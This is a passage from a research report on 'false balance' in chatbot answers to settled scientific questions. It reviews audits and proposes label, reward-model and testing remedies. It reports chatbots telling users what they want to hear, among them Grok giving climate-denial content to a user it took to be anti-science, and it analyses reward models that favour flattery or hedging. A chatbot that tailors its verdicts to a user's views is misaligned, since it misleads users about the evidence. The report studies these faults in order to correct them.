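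### Tests of larger chatbots

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. Each prompt stated a user's belief on one of ten topics and then asked a question about it. The paper counted an answer as "balanced" if it gave neither a yes nor a no. The share of balanced answers was usually zero and reached at most 11% across topics, models and settings. Such answers were clearly more common only on abortion and LGBT rights, where the questions were about values. Questions about human-caused warming did not stand out.

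This is the right pattern, but the prompts told the models to answer yes or no, so a model could give a balanced answer only by breaking that instruction. The rate could be much higher when people ask in their own words. The category also mixes refusals and hedges with two-sided answers.

The study is more informative about how little a user's stated opinion mattered. Half the questions were worded so that the correct answer agreed with the user, so a model that always followed the evidence would agree 50% of the time. On climate, the models agreed 54% of the time, as if 8% of their answers followed the user and the rest followed the evidence. When the prompt also told the model to focus on evidence for or against the user's view, the corresponding figure was 62.7%, or about 25% of answers. That is obedience to an instruction, and an auditor should leave such prompts out. (Adas and colleagues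 classed climate change as a matter of opinion, an odd choice for a question about whether humans are its main cause.)

A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found similar results for a different kind of falsehood, false narratives spread by foreign states. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against these narratives. The AI summaries at the top of search results pushed back less often, but still more often than not. An earlier NewsGuard audit was less encouraging about at least one company, Mistral, whose rate of falsehoods was 37% in both 2024 and 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

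Rejecting propaganda is closer to choosing A over D than to choosing B over C. An answer like C neither repeats a false narrative as fact nor corrects it, so a test that sorts answers only into "repeated" and "corrected" can't classify it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models than those Adas and colleagues tested, and no published study appears to have measured false balance on settled questions in the newest ones.

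### Health answers and thin evidence

One audit looked for false balance in chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five health topics, and two experts rated the answers. The experts paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

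However, the 49.6% counts every answer rated problematic, meaning that it could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. A confident error can do that as easily as a two-sided answer, so the figure isn't a rate of false balance. The models were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the version of ChatGPT as 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

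*Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (AIhub, 2026) reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where research is plentiful, though about a quarter of those answers were still problematic. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. Part of that gap may come from how the questions are worded. "Which supplements are best for overall health?", for example, calls for a list of products whether or not any of them work. The gap is still a reason to distrust low rates of false balance from tests that require a yes or no answer.

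On nutrition, chatbots may have the opposite fault to false balance and make open questions look settled. A co-author of the audit, writing for mysportscience, warned of confident language combined with weak evidence. Both faults can have the same cause. A chatbot that expressed about 75% confidence in everything would understate the evidence that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism and overstate the evidence for a supplement with two small trials behind it. If it were tested only on vaccines, it would seem to have a habit of balance. Adding open questions to the test would reveal that its wording ignores the strength of the evidence.

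### Reported cases

Individual cases show that chatbots can give fringe views too much space, but they don't explain why. The case closest to false balance involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who said Grok's third version was promoting fringe viewpoints in a way earlier versions hadn't. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok's reply attributed it to steps xAI had taken to make the chatbot "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views.

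A chatbot has no reliable record of its own training, so this is weak evidence about the cause. But if the explanation is right, the fault came from a company's decision about neutrality, not annotators' habits.

Investigators from the campaign group Global Witness talked to chatbots as two invented users, one with conventional views about science and one with conspiratorial views. Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025) reports that neither user had said anything about climate. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that Grok gave climate denial content to the user it took to be anti-science, and that ChatGPT's answers also differed between the two. The chatbots seem to have guessed what each user wanted to hear, rather than giving both the same two-sided answer, as a chatbot with a habit of false balance would have done.

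### Tracing the fault to a stage of training

If a chatbot gives false balance on neutral questions, the easiest thing to check is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The auditor can turn off web search, so that the chatbot can't repeat a page such as the CDC's, and ask the same questions under four conditions. These are no system prompt, the public product's prompt, a prompt with an instruction to be neutral, and a prompt with an instruction to follow the evidence. If only the product's prompt produces answers like C, the developer's wording is the cause. If they appear with no system prompt, the false balance comes from training. If the instruction to follow the evidence removes them, the chatbot can give the right verdict but doesn't by default.

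The next step is to compare versions of the same model from successive stages: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, the version trained on demonstrations of good answers, and the version trained on preferences. These invented rates of false balance on settled questions point to different sources:

| Base model | After demonstrations | After preferences | Where the habit came from |
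|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | The text the base model learned from |
| 5% | 30% | 30% | The demonstrations |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | The preference stage |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | The base text, and the preference stage removed it |

Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 independent answers from each version. Access is a bigger obstacle, because companies rarely release the middle version. The research institute Ai2 has published all three versions of its OLMo models.

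A base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. The auditor can get round this by putting the same few question-and-answer examples before every prompt, chosen so that they don't favour either kind of answer. A more sensitive method is to skip the writing and calculate how probable each version makes B and C, word by word. If preference training reached its optimum, the formula from the beginning of the report gives

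change in ln(probability of C / probability of B) = (rC − rB) / β

Suppose C was one-ninth as probable as B after training on demonstrations and equally probable after preference training. The log of the ratio of C's probability to B's rose by ln 9, or about 2.2. With β at 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.22, which corresponds to about 55% of annotators preferring C. The auditor can compare this gap with the one in the reward model's scores. If the two differ widely, something other than the reward changed the chatbot, such as a later round of training on checkable answers.

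Probabilities can also reveal a bias that a count of finished answers would miss. In the earlier table of outcomes, a 60% preference for balance raised the probability of a falsely balanced answer from 0.1% to only 5%. Few of that chatbot's answers would show false balance, even though the preference stage had made it about 50 times as common. The low scores in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* are compatible with such an increase.

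### Which comparison would implicate the annotators

If false balance rises during the preference stage, the labels may have caused it, or the reward model may have added the bias itself. To show that the labels caused the rise, the auditor has to repeat that stage with the same starting model, prompts, answers and settings, and change only the labels.

One run uses the original labels. Another replaces the labels with coin flips wherever two answers to a settled question differ in balance. Coin flips teach the reward model that the two kinds of answer are equally good, so they remove whatever the annotators' choices had taught it. A third run does the same for value questions. If false balance on settled questions was 5% before the preference stage, the results might look like this:

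| Labels | Annotators favour balance on settled questions | Their taste for balance on value questions has spread | The labels aren't the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coin flips on settled questions | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Coin flips on value questions | 30% | 5% | 30% |

In the middle column, annotators reasonably preferred two-sided answers about abortion and taxes, and the reward model generalized that preference to vaccines. This could easily happen in a dataset with many political prompts and few on disputed science. Real results may fall between the columns, and a run on a small model may not predict how the same labels would affect a large one.

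Only the first column suggests that annotators contributed to false balance, and only if people made the labels. Even then, finding out why they favoured balance would take an experiment on the annotators.

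## Correcting the labels and the reward model

A developer that finds false balance can correct it when collecting new labels, in its existing labels, or in the reward model. No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on false balance, so the evidence comes from related faults such as factual errors, vagueness and unsafe answers. The corrected reward model should score B, which says the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism and explains why some parents suspect it does, above C, which gives both views and no verdict. It should not, however, favour firm verdicts on questions that are open or depend on values.

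### Rewriting the instructions by question type

The cheapest change is to tell annotators what kind of question they are judging. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives a principled reason for doing so. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about a fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different people, instructions and ways of combining votes, so Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate parts. Applied to balance, the split might look like this:

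| Question | Instruction | Who judges | How to combine choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Choose the answer whose verdict matches the evidence. Mentioning dissent counts neither for nor against it. | People with relevant expertise | Majority vote |
| Open | Choose the answer that describes the uncertainty more accurately. | People with relevant expertise | Majority vote |
| Value | Choose the answer that people on each side would find fairer. | A representative sample of the public | Keep the share who chose each answer |

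Some evidence suggests that specific guidance improves labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write notes on each pair of answers, including how objective and how controversial the choice was, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then checked the notes and made the final choice. Plain human labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had the notes and guidelines, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools.

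These benchmarks cover general quality, so the gains may not extend to false balance. The method could even cause false balance if a language model marks the MMR question as controversial. The model might then write a guideline asking for both sides, and a conscientious annotator would choose C. An auditor should read the guidelines written for settled questions that the model marked as controversial.

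### Asking about accuracy and fairness separately

Factual errors can have little effect on a single overall score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of annotators marked ten kinds of error in AI answers and another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Asking annotators a separate question about accuracy would at least record their judgement of it.

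However, people don't keep the two judgements fully separate. The researchers also showed annotators some answers to a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant without making their facts wrong, yet annotators marked them as less factual. Someone who finds C pleasantly fair may likewise rate it as more accurate than it is. Asking different people about accuracy and fairness doesn't prevent this, because each reader still forms an overall impression. The paper suggests precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators as a partial remedy.

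The developer then has to turn separate ratings into one preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses AI judges to rate qualities such as faithfulness and correctness, then combines the ratings in a fixed order. When four judges rated the answers independently, 91.7% of 1,220 preferences kept their direction and 1.2% reversed.

For settled questions, comparing responses on accuracy first and using fairness only to break ties works better than averaging the two scores. If response B scores two points higher than response C for accuracy but three points lower for fairness, the average favours C, whereas comparing accuracy first favours B.

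### Giving annotators evidence

Annotators who choose C because they don't know the answer may choose differently if they can see the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence helped people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. On 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%.

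Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve people's performance over working alone. It helped them when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that AI explanations made people rely more on AI answers and miss more of the incorrect ones, while retrieved passages were a good compromise. A note for annotators should therefore quote a systematic review or a survey of experts, without recommending an answer.

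The benefit may not last as annotators gain experience. With practice, the unaided accuracy of Jain and colleagues' participants on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer should therefore keep retesting the notes.

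In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two AI models argued opposite sides of a factual claim about COVID-19, citing sources, and a person judged whether it was true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them, with gains of about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong side half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

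Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with Koehler's finding that opposing comments blur people's sense of how far experts agree. Koehler's participants read isolated comments and judged expert agreement, not the truth of a claim. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debaters answered each other over three rounds, and participants had to reach a verdict. An exchange of arguments can therefore help an annotator find the right answer even if a two-sided summary is a poor answer to give a user. But each debate takes about 11 minutes, so using one for each of the 784 comparisons needed to detect a 55% preference would take about 144 hours.

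Because C's individual statements are true, the note should also help the annotator judge whether the answer as a whole reflects the evidence.

### Sending settled questions to experts

Crowdworkers can be very poor at noticing factual errors. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared their judgements with experts' using Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Based on the crowdworkers' judgements, short, correct answers were rated 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955. With a gap that small, crowdworkers would prefer the correct answer only about 51% of the time. Experts were much better at identifying factual errors, though they missed some.

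Some developers already recruit this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required relevant degrees for science and mathematics tasks, and work experience for programming tasks. For each task, it also kept only the three annotations that agreed most with each other. This is a reasonable way to remove careless labels, but on a settled question it could discard the label from the one annotator who noticed the false balance.

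Experts could label only the pairs about settled questions that people still dispute. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, that was 1,000 of the 50,000 pairs, so three experts per pair would make 3,000 judgements instead of the 150,000 needed to label every pair.

Jain and colleagues had an AI rate the sentences it was confident about and had people rate the rest using search results and evidence. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This wouldn't be a safe way to find false balance, because C would never reach a person if the AI confidently rated it as accurate. Sorting items by question type avoids that problem.

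An epidemiologist can judge whether the MMR vaccine causes autism but has no special authority on whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children. Scientists may also prefer C because they are used to cautious wording. A developer should test them on a few matched pairs before relying on their labels.

### Relabelling existing data

A developer can also correct labels it already has. Movva and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals, even when the other answer was harmful. They selected up to 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other parts stayed within the original model's 95% interval.

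Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs like B and C on settled questions, and annotators chose C in 600. Swapping 400 of those labels leaves C with 200 wins, or 20%. The fitted reward gap in favour of C falls from ln(0.6 / 0.4) = +0.41 to ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. Deleting labels is less efficient, since the developer would have to remove 500 of C's wins to reach 20%.

Such a large change may be unnecessary. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum on the original labels would multiply the odds of C relative to B by about 58. After 400 swaps, it would divide them by about a million. With only 200 swaps, C's win rate against B would fall to 40%, and training would divide the odds by about 58.

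Swapping the wrong labels can distort the rewards for answers to other questions. Suppose only 320 of the 400 swaps are on settled questions, and the other 80 are on value questions where annotators had reasonably chosen a balanced answer. On the settled questions, C's share falls to 28% and its reward gap to −0.94. If annotators had chosen the balanced answer in 600 of the dataset's 1,000 value pairs, the swaps reduce that number to 520. The reward gap in favour of balance on value questions drops from 0.41 to 0.08, so the reward model loses most of its preference for balanced answers about abortion or taxes.

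This mistake is likely if the developer relies on Movva and colleagues' features alone, since these ignore the prompt and could select two-sided answers about vaccines and abortion alike. Before trusting relabelling for balance, a developer should show that:

1. **The selected pairs are the right ones.** Experts who can't see the labels should agree that the question is settled, that one answer is falsely balanced and that the other is better.
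2. **The choice of pairs matters.** The correction should work better than swapping the same number of labels at random.
3. **The effect carries over.** The reward model should prefer answers like B on settled topics that weren't among the swapped pairs.
4. **Other preferences survive.** On open and value questions, the reward model should still favour appropriately balanced answers.

The developer should check the size of the reward gap as well as which answer scores higher. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped labels at random in HH-RLHF and found that the reward gap and ranking accuracy didn't change together. The gap halved when 16.3% of pairs were swapped for one reward model and 32.6% for a larger one. When half the labels were swapped, so that they held no information about which answer was preferred, longer answers tended to score higher. Replacing suspect labels with coin flips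 may therefore teach a reward model to favour length unless the answers are equally long.

A gentler option is to give suspect labels less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this for a method that trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. At most half of the labels it flagged were wrong, so reversing them all would have created at least as many errors as it fixed. Even with 10–30% of labels deliberately reversed, the resulting chatbot won 53–55% of comparisons against one trained the ordinary way on clean labels, with a reward model as the judge.

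But those errors were random, unlike a shared preference for false balance. If most annotators choose C, a model trained on their choices may treat the labels favouring B as likely errors. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, which has a similar weakness because it would give more influence to people who consistently favour false balance. In the earlier example, where C won 56% of choices, removing the random choices raised its share to 59%.

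### Adding counterfactual pairs

A developer can add pairs that teach the reward model to stop favouring a feature instead of changing old labels, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They labelled the original chosen answer as better than the rewrite, mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and trained the reward model further.

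After the extra training, average miscalibration, the rate at which reward models and people chose different answers, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For vagueness, the closest of the five features to false balance, it fell by 22.8 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test, barely changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favoured these two features no more than people did, so the training overcorrected. A developer should therefore confirm that its reward model favours C too much before adding pairs against it.

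The method also needs adapting for false balance. When the rewrite starts from an answer that annotators already rejected, the reward model can often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about the added feature. Rewriting B as C and labeling B the winner would be better, because the verdict and its framing would then be the main difference between the two answers.

If the preferred answer in every new pair gives a firm verdict, the reward model may learn that firm verdicts are always better. The developer should add similar numbers of pairs in which a cautious answer is preferred to an overconfident one on an open question, and pairs in which a two-sided answer is preferred to a one-sided one on a value question. These pairs are easy to generate, but people still have to check which questions are settled.

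### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for answers that began with a hedge and for the same answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer:

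new h = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, the new h is (0, 4).

This reduced the penalty for hedged answers in all five reward models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 remained 70.1%. The right strength varied by model. In a related test, the researchers removed directions for low, medium and high stated confidence. At full strength, the correlation between one model's preferred confidence level and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength but barely changed at half strength.

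A developer could build a direction for false balance from many pairs like B and C. But balance is a fault only on some questions. If the direction is the same for vaccines and abortion, removing it lowers the reward for balance on both. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem with sycophancy. They couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

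Their hedging results are more encouraging. After the correction, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. If a reward model already encodes that B is correct but scores C higher for its presentation, removing a direction might let correctness determine the ranking. The correction needs little data and is easy to reverse, so it is worth trying as an experiment, but it is a poor choice as the only remedy.

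### Adding a reward for the right verdict

Another approach leaves the preference reward alone and adds a separate reward for factuality:

total reward = preference reward + w × verdict score

On settled questions, the verdict score could be 1 for a verdict that matches the evidence, 0 for no verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On other questions, it would be 0 for every answer. If annotators' choices put C ahead of B by 0.41, any weight w above 0.41 on the verdict score puts B ahead. A weight of 1 gives B a lead of 0.59, and a weight of 1.8 gives it a lead of 1.39, the same lead that swapping 400 labels gave it in the earlier example.

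The score has to cover the answer's overall verdict. If the score came from checking each sentence separately, as it does in Jain and colleagues' system, B and C could score the same and C would keep its lead of 0.41.

Training would reinforce scoring errors. A scorer that was right on 88% of questions, about as accurate as Jain and colleagues' AI was on sentences, could push the chatbot towards bad answers on the other 12%. Comparing answers with expert-approved verdicts is safer than asking an AI to research each one, but it covers only the questions on the experts' list.

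### How suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Work from May 2026 suggests that a correction can do what it was meant to do and still make a chatbot worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalised long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

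Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Once a chatbot can no longer earn reward through one feature, training pushes it harder towards other features that the reward model scores highly.

If a developer suppresses false balance, false certainty is likely to replace it. A chatbot can stop answering like C by learning when the evidence justifies a verdict, or by giving firm verdicts on everything, including whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, so there is already some pressure towards certainty. Nobody appears to have tested whether suppressing false balance leads to false certainty.

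Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out that a correction has replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training moves the chatbot towards answers that may be rare in the test set, and the answers it ends up giving depend on the model it started from. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

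A developer can test a corrected reward model by examining the answers it leads a chatbot to give. This can be done by training the chatbot briefly with the old and new reward models, or by having it write many answers and keeping the ones each reward model scores highest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the bias that the correction targets.

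### An acceptance test

A test for a false-balance correction should count three faults:

- **False balance on settled questions:** the answer presents the sides as comparable and doesn't say which one the evidence supports.
- **False certainty on open questions:** the answer gives a firmer verdict than the evidence allows.
- **One-sidedness on value questions:** the answer argues for one side although the user didn't ask it to.

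The developer should also count wrong verdicts on settled questions. Otherwise a correction could pass by turning answers like C into answers like D, which says that the vaccine causes autism. The questions should be neutral and open-ended, and they shouldn't appear in the data used for the correction. Graders shouldn't know which version of the chatbot wrote each answer.

These invented results show why all the counts matter:

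| Fault | Before | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False balance on settled questions | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Wrong verdict on settled questions | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| False certainty on open questions | 10% | 31% | 11% |
| One-sidedness on value questions | 8% | 15% | 9% |

A test that used only settled questions would favour Correction 1, which has mostly replaced one fault with others. Correction 2 is better.

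The developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. A reasonable rule would require false balance to fall by at least half and would reject any correction that might have raised another fault by five points or more. If false certainty is really unchanged at 10%, the number of independent answers needed from each version to rule out a five-point rise is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 445

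The test has a one-sided 5% risk of passing a correction that raised the fault by five points, and an 80% chance of passing one that left it unchanged. Each kind of question needs its own sample.

A general benchmark can't replace this test. Fein and colleagues treated a correction as harmless if it lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by less than five points. If disputed but settled questions made up 2% of a benchmark, a reward model could go from getting all of them right to all of them wrong and lose only two points.

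### Whether weight-of-evidence answers are the right target

All these remedies assume that B is better than C. The main argument for B is that it tells readers what the evidence shows without hiding that some people disagree. In the experiments on news, statements about the weight of evidence prevented much of the misunderstanding that contrarian views caused. B also shows a sceptical reader why the suspicion arose and what is wrong with it, whereas A gives only the correct verdict.

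The strongest objection is that someone has to decide which questions are settled. A developer may have commercial or political reasons to avoid certain verdicts. Official statements and expert agreement are both imperfect guides, as the CDC's page and the stomach ulcer case showed. A majority of annotators may not know the answer. A mistake could affect every answer the chatbot gives on the subject.

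Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority helps divide up the decision. Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is a factual question, so a belief's popularity among annotators is no reason to change the answer. But deciding how much agreement is enough to call a question settled is partly a value judgement, because it means weighing the harm of false balance against the harm of entrenching a mistake. Coyne suggests that a representative group can have authority over such choices if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. A public panel could therefore set the threshold and the rules of evidence, and experts could apply them to each question. The developer would publish the resulting list of settled questions, with sources and dates, so outsiders could challenge it.

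The threshold for calling a question settled also matters less for the answer than for the training data. An answer can include the finding that 93% of Koehler's economists agreed about the carbon tax, whether the threshold is 90% or 95%. The threshold only affects whether the developer uses the question to penalise balanced answers.

Another objection is that people who reject the consensus may stop using a chatbot that contradicts them, while C might keep them reading. Stray and colleagues' participants did approve less of answers that argued against their own side, but those answers were about questions of value. C would also keep these readers by leaving out the information they most need. B can be just as courteous, and a developer can test warmer versions of it before removing the verdict.

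When experts can't agree whether a question is settled, the developer should leave it out of the correction. Some false balance will remain, but that is better than training a chatbot to sound certain when the evidence may not justify it.
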